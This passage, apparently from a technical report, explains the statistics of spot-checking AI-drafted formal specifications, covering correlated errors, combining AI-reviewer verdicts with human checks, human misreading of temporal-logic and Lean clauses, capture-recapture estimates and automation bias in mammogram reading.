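Clauses often share the same kind of error. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that build formally verified software, gives several examples from an audit of its own specifications. Three specifications were meant to hold for any type of key, but none required the rule for comparing keys to be consistent. Another four involved the number of 1s in a string of bits, and all four failed when that number was too large for a 64-bit word. In AuXSpec's sample, all ten errors were also of the same kind, a missing input limit.

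A sample provides less evidence than its size suggests when its items share causes of error. In *VeRA*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn competition mathematics problems into small programs, each of which generates new versions of a problem and computes their answers. Experts audited 209 of these variants and found no errors. If the variants are independent, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is 1.4%. But the 209 variants came from 149 families, and all the variants in a family share one answer program, so a mistake in that program could make several of them wrong. Counting each family once raises the limit to 2.0%.

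The correction is mild because most of the audited families contributed only one variant. Suppose instead that a team reads 100 clauses, five that a model produced from each of 20 templates, and that a mistake in a template spoils every clause made from it. The team has made only 20 independent observations, not 100, so if it finds no mistakes, the upper limit is 13.9% instead of 2.95%.

Whether the team needs this correction depends on how it draws its sample and what it wants to claim. Suppose the 900 accepted clauses come from 90 templates of ten clauses each, and three templates are wrong, so 30 clauses are wrong.

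- If the team draws 100 clauses individually at random, it has a 3% chance of missing all 30, exactly as if they were scattered. The limit of 25 errors for a clean sample remains valid.
- If the team draws ten templates at random and reads all of their clauses, perhaps because related clauses are quicker to read together, it has a 70% chance of seeing no errors.
- If the team reads one clause from each of the 90 templates, it is certain to find all three mistakes.

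So a team that knows which clauses share a template should spread its checks across the templates. It often won't know, because nothing marks the clauses affected by a misunderstanding in the drafting model. In that case, drawing clauses individually is the safe choice.

A team can't avoid the correction if it wants to extend its claim to specifications it hasn't sampled, such as the next one from the same model. All the clauses it read may reflect one prompt and one reading of the requirements, and Mandap and colleagues warn that a shared prompt history can invalidate the formula. The team may then learn less about the next specification from nine hundred clauses in one specification than from ten clauses in each of ten others.

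Reading clauses one at a time can also miss contradictions between them. In *Vero*, two specifications for a small function that classifies characters in a text encoding contradicted each other. A reader who sees only one of the two may have no reason to object to it.

### One disastrous clause

Suppose only one of the 900 accepted clauses is wrong, but it sets the maximum dose of a drug pump ten times too high. The residual error rate is low, at 0.11%, but a random sample of 100 clauses will miss the error eight times out of nine.

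Formal specifications are especially vulnerable to errors in unread clauses because their clauses depend on each other. If a mistake in one precondition of a 900-clause specification rules out every input, every program meets the specification, and a proof of correctness is worthless even if the other 899 clauses are correct.

The number of checks needed rises steeply as the claimed number of errors approaches zero. For a specification with 900 accepted clauses, these are the numbers of clean checks needed for 95% confidence.

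| Claim about the 900 accepted clauses | Clean checks needed |
|---|---|
| At most 25 are wrong | 97 |
| At most 9 are wrong | 232 |
| At most 4 are wrong | 405 |
| At most 1 is wrong | 699 |
| None is wrong | 855 |

A cleverer procedure would not help much. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that any valid method for ruling out m or more errors among N unread items must read, on average, at least

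(1 − β − δ) × N / m

of them when there are in fact no errors. Here δ is the permitted chance of giving the all-clear when m or more errors exist, and β is the permitted chance of withholding it when there are none. If both are 5%, ruling out even a single error among 900 clauses takes at least 810 checks on average. This holds even if the team chooses each clause in the light of what it has already read, and even if it reads every flagged clause as well.

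In the proof, m errors are hidden at random among the N items. A method that checks only a small fraction of the items will probably miss every error. When it does, it has the same evidence it would get from a flawless specification, so it must give the same answer for both.

This argument applies only if the method must work wherever the errors are. A team that knows which clauses must not contain errors can avoid the result by treating those clauses separately. If a hazard analysis shows that only 40 of the 900 accepted clauses could cause a disaster, the team can read all 40. Dodge and Romig made the same exception in 1941, writing that characteristics of vital importance may not be candidates for sampling if inspecting every piece is feasible.

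Reading all 40 critical clauses somewhat weakens the claim the team can make about the other 860, because only 60 checks are left for them. If those checks find no errors, the team can claim that at most 40 of the 860 are wrong. If it had instead spent all 100 checks on a random sample of the full 900 and found no errors, the limit would have been 25. But the team now knows that all 40 critical clauses are right, which the random sample could not have shown.

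Bańka and Chudziak give a formula for how much assurance a decision requires. If accepting a good document brings a benefit V and accepting a bad one causes a loss L, the reviewer should accept only if the probability that a document that passes is good is at least L / (V + L). When the loss is 99 times the benefit, this threshold is 99%. If a 900-clause document is equally likely at the start to contain one error or none, the team would have to read 891 clauses to reach that threshold, so sampling would save almost no reading.

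All of this depends on the list of critical clauses being complete. If the hazard analysis overlooked a dangerous clause, the team will read it only if it falls in the random sample, which it probably won't. A safety condition that the drafting model never wrote isn't on any list of clauses. Engineers can trace most of the ways a drug pump could harm a patient, but nobody can do the same for a general-purpose AI assistant, so a team can't be confident that 40 clauses, or 400, include all the ones that could lead to a disaster.

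## Can the AI reviewer's verdicts replace some of the human checks?

The limits above use only the human verdicts, although the AI reviewer has judged all 1,000 clauses. The team can combine the two with statistical methods that use the few clauses people also judged to correct the AI reviewer's overall count.

In the running example, the best of these methods would reduce the number of human checks needed to estimate what share of the whole specification is right by between a fifth and a third. A cruder method would give a much worse estimate than ignoring the AI reviewer.

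### The Rogan–Gladen correction

In 1978 Rogan and Gladen published a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Choi and colleagues apply it to AI judges, using four quantities:

- θ is the true share of clauses that are right.
- q is the share of clauses that the reviewer accepts.
- s is the chance that it accepts a right clause.
- α is the chance that it accepts a wrong clause.

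(In the earlier formula for the residual error rate, s stood for the reviewer's sensitivity to wrong clauses. That sensitivity is 1 − α here.)

The accepted clauses are a mixture of right and wrong ones, so q = sθ + α(1 − θ). Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (q − α) / (s − α)

In the running example, q is 900/1,000, s is 873/933 and α is 27/67. The formula gives (0.9000 − 0.4030) / (0.9357 − 0.4030), or 93.3%, which is the true share.

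The team knows q but has to estimate s and α from its human checks. If it draws 200 clauses at random, about 187 will be right and 13 wrong, so both estimates are uncertain. The corrected figure is then typically off by 3.6 percentage points, while the share of the 200 clauses that people found right is typically off by 1.8 points.

The correction does badly because it uses the human checks only to measure the reviewer and leaves out the most direct evidence, which is how many of the checked clauses were right. It also magnifies mistakes, so estimating s one point too low raises the result by 1.8 points.

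### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from the average of the AI verdicts and add the average difference between the human and AI verdicts on the checked items:

estimate = AI average over all clauses + average of (human − AI) over checked clauses

A verdict of "right" counts as 1 and "wrong" as 0. The human verdict minus the reviewer's is +1 for a right clause that the reviewer flagged, −1 for a wrong clause that it accepted, and 0 where the two verdicts match. Among 200 random clauses, the team will find on average 12 +1 cases and 5.4 −1 cases. The estimate is 0.900 + (12 − 5.4)/200, or 93.3%.

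This method is typically off by 2.1 points, which is better than the Rogan–Gladen correction but still worse than ignoring the reviewer. The reviewer wrongly flags 60 clauses and wrongly accepts 27, for a total of 87 errors. Assuming that every clause was right would produce only 67.

*PPI++* (2023) introduces a refinement that gives the AI verdicts a weight λ:

estimate = share right in the sample + λ × (share accepted overall − share accepted in the sample)

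If λ is 0, the team ignores the AI reviewer, and if λ is 1, it uses the original method. Suppose the 200 checked clauses include 24 flagged ones instead of the expected 20, and people find 15 errors. The sample is 92.5% right, but this figure is probably too low because the sample has too many flagged clauses. The reviewer accepted 88% of the sample and 90% of the whole specification. The original method adds this full two-point difference to 92.5% and gets 94.5%, which is too high. The best λ here is 0.37, the difference between the shares of accepted and flagged clauses that are right (97% and 60%). With that λ, the estimate is 93.2%.

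| How the team uses 200 random checks | Typical error, in points | Equivalent number of plain random checks |
|---|---|---|
| Human verdicts alone | 1.8 | 200 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 3.6 | 49 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.1 | 146 |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best weight | 1.6 | 249 |

(These figures ignore the finite-population correction and assume that the team knows the best weight.)

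Chen, Lu and colleagues prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) that the three AI-assisted methods keep this order in large samples whenever the judge is imperfect but better than chance. They also tested the methods on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models. For each of three pairs of models, they estimated how often people preferred the first model, using a random 10% of the votes and an AI judge's verdicts. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with the tuned weight, 35 to 44 with the original method and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen.

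These tests had only 41 to 49 human votes each. The usual formula gives an interval about 25 points wide for that many votes alone, so the AI judges apparently didn't reduce the number of human votes needed. One possible reason is that the weight has to be estimated from the same few votes. Choi and colleagues cite two 2025 studies which found that estimating the weight can add substantial uncertainty when human labels are scarce.

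### When the reviewer accepts nearly everything

All these methods depend on the gap s − α, which is the difference between the reviewer's acceptance rates for right and wrong clauses. A lenient reviewer that accepts 98% of right clauses and 90% of wrong ones has a gap of only 0.08, compared with 0.53 for the reviewer in the running example. Yet its verdicts are correct on slightly more clauses, about 92% compared with 91.3%.

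The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by this gap, so it multiplies any uncertainty in q, s or α by 1/0.08, or 12.5. If the team estimated s as 97% instead of 98%, it would conclude that 107% of the clauses were right. With 200 random checks, the estimate's typical error would be about 14 percentage points. Tuned prediction-powered inference avoids this problem, but 200 checks with it would be only about as precise as 203 checks without the AI's verdicts.

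The gap disappears when the team estimates the residual error rate, because that rate concerns only the 900 accepted clauses, and the reviewer gave all of them the same verdict. Within this group, s and α are both 1, and the formula becomes 0/0. The verdicts therefore can't tighten the earlier limit of 25 wrong clauses after 100 clean checks. To tighten it, the team would need information that varies among the accepted clauses, such as a second reviewer's verdicts or a confidence score.

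### A test of 56 pairs

In October 2026 Choi and colleagues measured how often an AI judge would save human labels in practice. Eight models each judged the answers of the other seven, which made 56 pairs of target and verifier on each of two multiple-choice benchmarks. For each pair, the researchers calculated the label efficiency. This is the number of human labels that plain random checking needs, divided by the number that the Rogan–Gladen correction needs for the same precision:

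label efficiency = θ(1 − θ)(s − α)² / [θ√(s(1 − s)) + (1 − θ)√(α(1 − α))]²

A label efficiency above 1 means the verifier saves human labels. Only 6 of the 56 pairs exceeded 1 on MMLU-Pro, which is text-only, and none did on MMMU-Pro, which includes images. The best pair was GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, at 1.45.

When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers, 84% of its verdicts were correct, but its label efficiency was only 0.25, so the correction would need four times as many human labels as plain checking. GPT-5.5 had answered 80.5% of the questions correctly, so accepting every answer would have given 80.5% accuracy. A verifier could have the same accuracy and label efficiency as Claude Sonnet 5 while accepting, for example, 94% of right answers and 58% of wrong ones.

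The formula gives a best case for the verifier because it assumes an unlimited supply of AI verdicts and the ideal mix of right and wrong items for measuring s and α. In the running example, where the label efficiency is 0.26, the ideal mix for 200 checks includes about 25 wrong clauses. Finding that many by reading clauses at random would take about 370 checks.

Paying for the AI verdicts reduces the advantage further. They become worthwhile once a human label costs more than about 9 cents for the best of the six pairs, or more than $21.55 for the weakest. Having an expert read a formal clause could easily cost that much, so for specifications the price of AI judging is probably a smaller obstacle than the reviewer's leniency.

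The Rogan–Gladen correction causes part of the poor result. For the verifier with the 94% and 58% rates, prediction-powered inference with the best weight would make each human check worth about 1.2 checks used without the AI verdicts. A label efficiency below 1 therefore shows only that Rogan–Gladen is a bad way to use the verdicts, which may still be useful with another method.

### A limit on the savings

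Even the best correction can save only so much. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that if people label a random sample, no unbiased method can make each human label worth more than

1 / (1 − ρ²)

plain ones, where ρ is the correlation between the human and AI verdicts. Collecting more AI verdicts doesn't raise this ceiling. In the running example, ρ is about 0.44 and the ceiling is 1.25, which the tuned method reaches.

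Their main result is that if a judge's verdicts are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model's answers, then ρ² is at most one half, so using the verdicts can at most double the effective number of human labels. The condition holds in the running example, where the reviewer judges 91.3% of clauses correctly and the drafting model gets 93.3% right.

The condition means that at least half of the reviewer's flags are false alarms. A reviewer that meets it can still catch nearly all the wrong clauses. If it flagged all 67 wrong clauses along with 67 right ones, a human check combined with its verdicts would be worth about 1.9 human checks alone.

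The ceiling mostly held in experiments on MMLU, an older multiple-choice test, and MT-Bench, where a judge compares chatbot answers. With yes-or-no verdicts, the calculated savings exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. When Dorner and colleagues used a judge's stated probabilities instead, the savings increased but stayed below a factor of two when the evaluated model was at least as good as the judge.

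An AI reviewer that often agrees with people may still not save any human checks. If a reviewer flagged 100 of the 1,000 clauses at random, about 85% of its 1,000 verdicts would still be correct, but they would contain no information about the clauses.

Judges can exceed the factor-of-two limit if judging is easier than the original task. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model, the limit rises to four. In the mathematical statements that Zhang and colleagues audited, the drafting agent got about 30% wrong, while the judges gave the wrong verdict on only about 9%. By the same formula, each human check there could be worth about 2.6 checks made without the judges. But when the same judge graded newer drafting models, nearly all its rejections appeared to be false alarms. If so, the limit of two applies again. An AI reviewer may therefore save fewer human checks as the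 drafting model improves.

### Letting the AI choose what people check

Dorner's limit assumes that people check a random sample. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, instead use a model's uncertainty to set each item's chance of a human label. Their estimate is the average, over all items, of

prediction + (human label − prediction) / inclusion probability

The second part is zero for unchecked items and uses the same inverse weights as before for the rest. The ideal inclusion probabilities follow the square-root rule that Li and colleagues start from.

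In the running example, a good prediction would give each accepted clause a 97% chance of being right and each flagged clause a 60% chance. The ideal rule then checks flagged clauses at almost three times the rate of accepted ones, which means checking about 48 flagged clauses and 152 accepted ones. The typical error falls to 1.4 points, so the 200 checks give about the same precision as 305 plain ones. This is essentially Neyman allocation with the reviewer's verdicts as the strata, so it also needs a pilot or an earlier audit.

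Zrnic and Candès report much larger savings on three real datasets.

| What they estimated | Labels saved compared with human labels alone | Labels saved compared with random checks plus predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of two candidates' messaging after the 2020 US election | More than 70% for one, more than 85% for the other | About 25% |
| Relationship between age and income in census data | About 80% | More than 60% |
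| Link between two properties of proteins | More than 75% | 20–25% |

In the survey and protein studies, most of the saving came from the predictions and less from choosing which items to label. For the survey and census data, the researchers had trained the predictive model on a separate half of the labelled data, and the savings don't count those labels. A team with a new kind of specification has no such labelled data. When Zrnic and Candès trained the survey model on only ten labelled answers, active selection did worse than random checks with the same model, until they let the model learn from new answers as they collected them.

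Later work has focused on this weakness. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, say the original method is brittle when the uncertainty scores are noisy, and they learn from the data a smoother rule for choosing items. Wu (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, picks each new item from all the unlabelled ones and updates the predictions as labels arrive. Across eight datasets, this usually beat the older step-by-step method, but comparisons with simpler methods, including uniform sampling, showed that the extra adaptivity sometimes hurts. None of these studies used formal clauses.

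### The checked clauses have to be representative

Every correction assumes that the reviewer behaves on the checked clauses as it does on the rest. Rogan–Gladen requires the correct clauses in the sample to be representative of all correct clauses, and likewise for the incorrect ones. The basic form of prediction-powered inference requires the checked and unchecked clauses to come from the same population.

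This assumption fails most easily when a team reuses old checks. Suppose the team measured its reviewer on an earlier specification by a weaker drafting model, and the reviewer accepted 10% of the wrong clauses there, compared with 40% in the running example. With that α and the same s, the Rogan–Gladen correction would estimate 43 wrong clauses in the running example instead of 67. It would also imply that the reviewer had accepted about 4 wrong clauses, when it had accepted 27. A new drafting model can easily cause such a change, because its remaining errors may be ones that the reviewer also makes.

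*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports large differences of this kind between two models that answered the same questions. When Mistral Large judged mathematics answers, its gap s − α was 0.40 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.52 for Qwen 2.5 7B. On biology questions the gaps were 0.09 and 0.38. Using one model's calibration for both can reverse a comparison, and in one case the corrected estimate confidently favoured the less accurate model. In a simulation with a weak judge and a large difference between the gaps, the shared correction gave worse estimates than the raw AI verdicts.

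The reviewer's behaviour can also vary within a specification. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that estimates can be biased or unstable when a judge performs unevenly across items, and offers a version of its method that treats groups of items separately. A team that reads only short clauses, or those its experts understand best, can't safely apply the resulting correction to other clauses.

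The team can avoid this problem by drawing the checked clauses at random from the current specification, with known inclusion probabilities. If the team wants to reuse an earlier calibration instead, Fiedler recommends first measuring the gap separately for each drafting model. A difference clearly above or below zero rules out reuse, but a small measured difference doesn't prove that reuse is safe. Measuring the gaps also requires new human labels, which offsets part of the savings the team hoped for.

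## How accurately do people judge a formal clause?

People often fail to recognise a wrong clause when they read it, contrary to the assumption behind every limit so far. In an experiment with 62 people, most of them without formal training, participants misjudged unsafe specifications more often than not. Researchers who work with temporal logic misread 15% to 20% of short formulas. An expert who checked Lean specifications against a fixed list of questions seems to have done better, but also missed errors.

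A team needs to know the readers' sensitivity, which can be low even when their overall accuracy is high. Someone who approved all 900 accepted clauses in the running example without reading them would judge 97% of them correctly but have a sensitivity of zero.

### Rules for a robot

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked people to check the rules for a team of robots in a simple game. The robots had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding stationary opponents. The rules were written in signal temporal logic, a notation for what must be true at which times. F[0,30](at the flag), for example, means that a robot is at the flag at some moment in the first 30 steps. With G instead of F, the robot would have to be there the whole time. A set of rules, or specification, was valid only if every plan that obeyed it would win the game.

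Each person judged 30 cases and had three possible answers: valid, invalid because no plan could obey the rules, or invalid because some permitted plan would lose. On average they got 45% right, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half of the specifications were valid, so a person who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

Participants leaned towards "valid". More often than not, they judged valid specifications correctly and misjudged those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people stopped after finding one winning plan, although a single losing plan makes a specification invalid. This is the more serious kind of mistake for spot checks because it lets wrong clauses through. The scoring was a little harsh, though, because someone who saw that a specification was invalid but gave the wrong reason got no credit.

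Participants preferred an English translation to the formulas, but they were not measurably more accurate with the translation or a decision tree than with the formulas. Accuracy rose only weakly with familiarity with formal methods. The 13 people who were familiar with them were very confident, and about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so a team can't rely on an expert's confidence to decide which verdicts to recheck.

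In a follow-up with 55 people, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, tested whether people judge specifications better if they have to work through examples. Participants had to answer either valid or invalid. Two groups had to draw routes before answering. They could call a specification valid only after drawing three routes that obeyed the rules and won, and invalid only after drawing one that obeyed the rules and lost. For one of these groups, software rejected any route that broke the rules. A control group just read the specification.

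The group that drew routes with the software's feedback got 67% right, the group that drew them without feedback got 66%, and the control group got 62%. These differences could be due to chance, and guessing would have given 50%. Drawing routes took about twice as long. This time people were not significantly worse at judging invalid specifications than valid ones, so the tendency to answer "valid" may depend on how the task is set up.

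Working through examples can even mislead people. When a specification was invalid, people who misjudged it were more likely to have drawn routes that obeyed the rules. This makes sense because people could answer "valid" after drawing three good routes, which don't rule out a bad fourth. One participant took a better approach, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught.

Both experiments were harder than a typical spot check because most participants were new to the notation and had to think through everything a whole specification allowed. But the task was easier in that everybody knew exactly what winning meant. For a general-purpose AI assistant, two careful readers may disagree about the intent itself, and then it isn't clear which verdicts count as misses.

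### Misreading a single operator

People also make mistakes with short formulas. Linear temporal logic describes sequences of states with operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began their study of it after a research talk on robot planning. The speaker's introduction to the logic contained a mistake, and neither the speaker nor an audience with some knowledge of the logic noticed it. The researchers asked students and other researchers to translate short formulas into English, which is roughly what a spot check requires, and English sentences into formulas.

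In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues later collected more than 3,000 further responses, some from attendees of a specialist symposium and others from students who had only read a textbook chapter.

| Who answered | Formulas described wrongly | Formulas written wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| First study, 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| First study, 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
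| First study, 11 students thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |
| Later study, 24 respondents from the symposium survey | 20% | 34% |
| Later study, 31 novices before any lecture | 48% | 66% |
| Later study, 24 students from the same course after a lecture | 39% | 63% |

The groups answered different questions, so small differences between rows mean little. But every group made fewer mistakes reading formulas than writing them, which is mildly encouraging for spot checks.

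Many of the mistakes follow a pattern. In this logic, "x until y" requires y to happen eventually, but half of the 57 students and 9 of the 11 who thought aloud believed that x could go on forever without y. Others thought that x had to stop once y began. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "The robot's motor is always on until it reaches the destination", which in English suggests that the motor then stops. The formula "on until destination" allows the motor to keep running, but a reader who thinks "until" forces it to stop would approve the formula.

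The word "always" causes a similar problem. A formula that says "if the light is red, it will be red three steps later" applies only to the first moment unless "always" comes before it. Many readers thought such a formula applied to every moment even without the word. When people wrote formulas themselves, leaving out an "always" was their most common mistake. A drafting model that had learned this mistake from human writing would produce errors that human readers are especially likely to miss, because they often supply the missing word in their heads.

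These percentages don't translate directly into sensitivity. A reader who misreads a wrong clause approves it only if the misreading happens to match the intent. Misreading could also lead a reader to reject a correct clause.

### Judging examples instead of formulas

Some of the same researchers have since tried to avoid the reading problem altogether. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool in which an AI model proposes several formal versions of a request. Software then finds concrete cases on which these candidates differ, and a person accepts or rejects each case. The tool drops a candidate after two of the person's verdicts contradict it.

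The team tested this on regular expressions, which are formal patterns for text such as dates. Each column in the table below represents 50 people.

| Problem | Chose from a list of candidates | Judged examples, list visible | Judged examples, list hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words made of a and b | 22% right | 60% | 72% |
| Times of day | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Dates (no candidate correct) | 26% | 70% | 66% |
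| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |

The dates problem comes closest to a spot check of a wrong clause, because every candidate was faulty. Only 26% of the people who read the candidates rejected them all, compared with about two thirds of those who judged examples. Some people in the second group may have done so by accident, since misjudging a few examples can also eliminate every candidate. On the variable names problem, results did not differ significantly between the two methods.

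Prasad and colleagues also report that novices using the tool matched people trained in temporal logic. Using the tool takes more work for each formula. In the temporal-logic study, the typical participant judged 8 examples when there were 3 candidates and 13 when there were 9. The tool mostly shows cases where the candidates differ, so an error they all share may never come up.

### An expert with a rubric

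The best evidence on expert readers comes from the review of AuXSpec's 300 benchmark problems. The reviewer knew Lean and used a rubric from Wang and colleagues with one question for each component. The questions were whether the precondition admits exactly the inputs that the constraints describe, and whether the postcondition includes every condition that the description places on the answer. The reviewer recorded an error only with a test case that exposed it, a written explanation and a corrected file that passed the tests.

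The second check was an attempt to prove that the logical and executable versions of each postcondition agree. Together, the two checks found specification errors in 14 problems.

| | Exposed by a proof attempt | Not exposed by a proof attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the reviewer | 3 | 9 |
| Missed by the reviewer | 2 | unknown |

The reviewer found 12 of the 14 known errors, or 86%. This figure is too high, because the 14 don't include errors that both the reviewer and the proof attempts missed. A fairer test uses only the five errors that the proof attempts exposed. The reviewer found three of those, a sensitivity of 60%, but the sample is so small that the 95% interval runs from 23% to 88%.

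One of the two misses was the clause "for all i, i < n → A ↔ B", which rejected every output. Lean applies → before ↔, much as arithmetic applies × before +, so the limit "i < n" covers only A. A person naturally reads it as covering the whole statement, so that A must hold exactly when B does at every position inside the list. Knowing the intent usually helps a human reader greatly, but here it probably made the mistake harder to see, because the text looks like what the author meant. Adding brackets, as in "i < n → (A ↔ B)", would fix the clause.

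The other miss is more debatable. An executable postcondition compared distances using floating-point numbers, which Lean's proofs treat as a black box, so nobody could prove that the two versions agree. A reader comparing the clause with the problem description might reasonably have found nothing wrong with it.

The rubric may explain the difference between this reviewer and Siu's participants, but so may the reviewer's expertise, the clear problem descriptions and the different notation. No experiment here separates these effects.

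### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Capture-recapture estimates how many errors both checks missed. Biologists use it to count the fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch. If 10 of the 50 fish in the second batch have marks, the first catch probably took about a fifth of the population. If that first catch was 100 fish, the lake holds about 500.

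For specifications, the reviewer's findings are the first catch and the proof attempts' findings are the second:

estimated total = found by the first × found by the second ÷ found by both

Here this gives 12 × 5 / 3 = 20 errors. Since the two methods found 14, about six would remain.

The small numbers alone make this estimate shaky. An overlap of two instead of three would give 30, and an overlap of four would give 15. Leaving out the debatable floating-point error lowers the estimate to 12 × 4 / 3 = 16.

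The two methods also tend to find different errors, a problem that a larger sample wouldn't fix. The proofs could not find the nine misunderstandings that both versions of a postcondition shared. Wang and colleagues settled all of the equivalence theorems, so the five errors they exposed are probably the only ones that the two versions didn't share.

The estimate of 20 therefore depends on the reviewer being equally good at catching both kinds of error. If the reviewer also caught 60% of the shared misunderstandings, there were 9 / 0.6 = 15 of them, and the other five bring the total to 20. If the reviewer caught 90% of them, there were 10 and the total is 15. At 30%, the total is 35. A missing condition may well be easier to spot than a misplaced bracket, in which case 20 is too high. When two checkers specialise in different errors, their findings overlap less than the formula assumes,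 so it overestimates the total.

Two checkers with the same blind spots cause the opposite mistake, as the two AI reviewers did in Song's experiment. Suppose a specification has 40 wrong clauses, half of them easy to spot and half hard, and each checker independently finds 90% of the easy errors and 10% of the hard ones. On average, each finds 20 errors, and both find the same 16.4 or so. The formula gives 20 × 20 / 16.4, or about 24 errors in total. Together the checkers have already found nearly 24, so the team would conclude that almost none are left, when about 16 remain.

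Two people with the same training and rubric are likely to resemble these checkers. Two AuXSpec authors independently read the same 20 model-written specifications and found the same two errors. Capture-recapture would estimate the total at 2 × 2 / 2 = 2, with none missed, but the estimate would be the same if the specifications also contained errors of a type that neither author looked for.

For similar checkers, the estimate is therefore more useful as a rough minimum. If it exceeds what the team can tolerate, the team has a good reason to reject the specification, but a low estimate is a poor reason to accept it.

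### Correcting the limits

The limits on the error rate are easier to repair. Let r be the share of accepted clauses that are wrong and h the readers' sensitivity. One random check then turns up an error with probability h × r instead of r, so n checks find nothing with probability (1 − hr)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the corrected 95% limit:

r = (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / h

This is the earlier limit divided by the sensitivity.

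| Readers' sensitivity | Limit after 100 clean checks | Clean checks needed for a limit of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.95% | 299 |
| 0.9 | 3.3% | 332 |
| 0.7 | 4.2% | 427 |
| 0.6 | 4.9% | 498 |
| 0.4 | 7.4% | 748 |

In the running example of 900 accepted clauses, 100 clean checks gave a limit of 25 wrong clauses. If the readers' sensitivity is 0.7, dividing by 0.7 raises that limit to 36. The same division works when readers find errors, so the limit of 7.57% from three errors in 100 checks becomes 10.8%. False alarms don't weaken the limit for a clean sample, because they can only make a clean result less likely.

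The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of h. With AuXSpec's interval of 23% to 88%, the limit after 100 clean checks ranges from 3.3% to 12.8%. If a team instead tested its readers on 100 wrong clauses and they recognised 60, the interval for h would be 50% to 69%, and the limit would be between 4.3% and 5.9%. A cautious team would use the lower end of the interval for h, which gives the higher limit.

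Missed errors also lower the estimate of the total number of wrong clauses. Suppose the team reads all 100 flagged clauses and a random 100 of the accepted ones, with a sensitivity of 0.7. On average it will find 28 of the 40 wrong flagged clauses and 2.1 of the 3 wrong clauses in the random sample. Counting each wrong clause found in the sample nine times gives an estimate of about 47, and dividing by 0.7 gives the true total of 67.

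The team's estimate of the AI reviewer's sensitivity stays at 60% if readers miss the same share of errors among flagged and accepted clauses. But if they recognise 70% of the errors among flagged clauses and only 40% among accepted ones, the estimate rises to 28 / (28 + 10.8), or 72%, because people missed many of the errors that the AI reviewer missed. This is a realistic worry, since the wrong clauses that an AI reviewer accepts may be harder to spot, and its approval may make people read less carefully.

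## Do people miss more errors when an AI reviewer has approved them?

People probably do miss more errors when an AI reviewer has approved them, although none of the experiments below used formal clauses. The closest comparison comes from breast screening, where experienced readers typically found 71% of a set of cancers on their own. When they read the same images alongside an AI system that had missed those cancers, they found 39%. Other experiments found smaller effects or none, and in one study people judged an AI's mistakes more harshly than a colleague's.

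Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's verdict. It covers two different mistakes:

- A person accepts a wrong suggestion. The software marks a harmless spot on an X-ray, and the radiologist calls it suspicious.
- A person overlooks a problem because the machine reported none. The software leaves a tumour unmarked, and the radiologist passes over it.

A human reader checking a specification may agree with an AI reviewer that flags a correct clause, which wastes effort and may spoil the clause. The reader may also agree with an AI reviewer that accepts a wrong clause. The second mistake is the one that matters for spot checks of accepted clauses, but several of the best-known experiments measured only the first.

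The two can overlap. An AI reviewer may leave a clause unflagged, or it may write a paragraph explaining why the clause is correct, which is itself a suggestion.

### Cancers that the software left unmarked

Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Hospitals used it long before today's AI systems, and in 2004 Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues were studying how its mistakes affected the people reading the mammograms.

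In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008), eight trained readers looked at old mammograms, first without marks from the detection software and then with them. The readers recommended further tests in 97 of 119 cases (82%) when a mark was on the cancer, and in 29 of 193 (15%) when no mark was.

Most of these many misses were probably not oversights. Doctors had diagnosed nearly all the unmarked cancers only later, sometimes years after the mammogram, so many would have been barely visible. Nobody recorded a separate final decision without the software, so the figures don't show how many of these cancers the readers would have missed anyway.

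In *Automation bias in action*, published in July 2026, Taib, Partridge and colleagues studied ten mammogram readers from Britain's National Health Service, with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers read mammograms without AI, and six weeks later the same readers read them again with a commercial AI system that marked suspicious areas. Cameras tracked their eyes.

The final set had 60 cases, including 14 cancers that the AI had missed. On those 14, median sensitivity, which directly measures how often readers caught the cancers, fell from 71% to 39%, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade-press report on the study.

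On healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, readers gave the correct all-clear 39% of the time with the AI and 21% without it, so they did not become more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Because everyone read without the AI first, the design can't rule out that readers became more reluctant to report anything in the second round. That would lower sensitivity and raise the number of correct all-clears, so the missing marks may account for only part of the 32-point drop.

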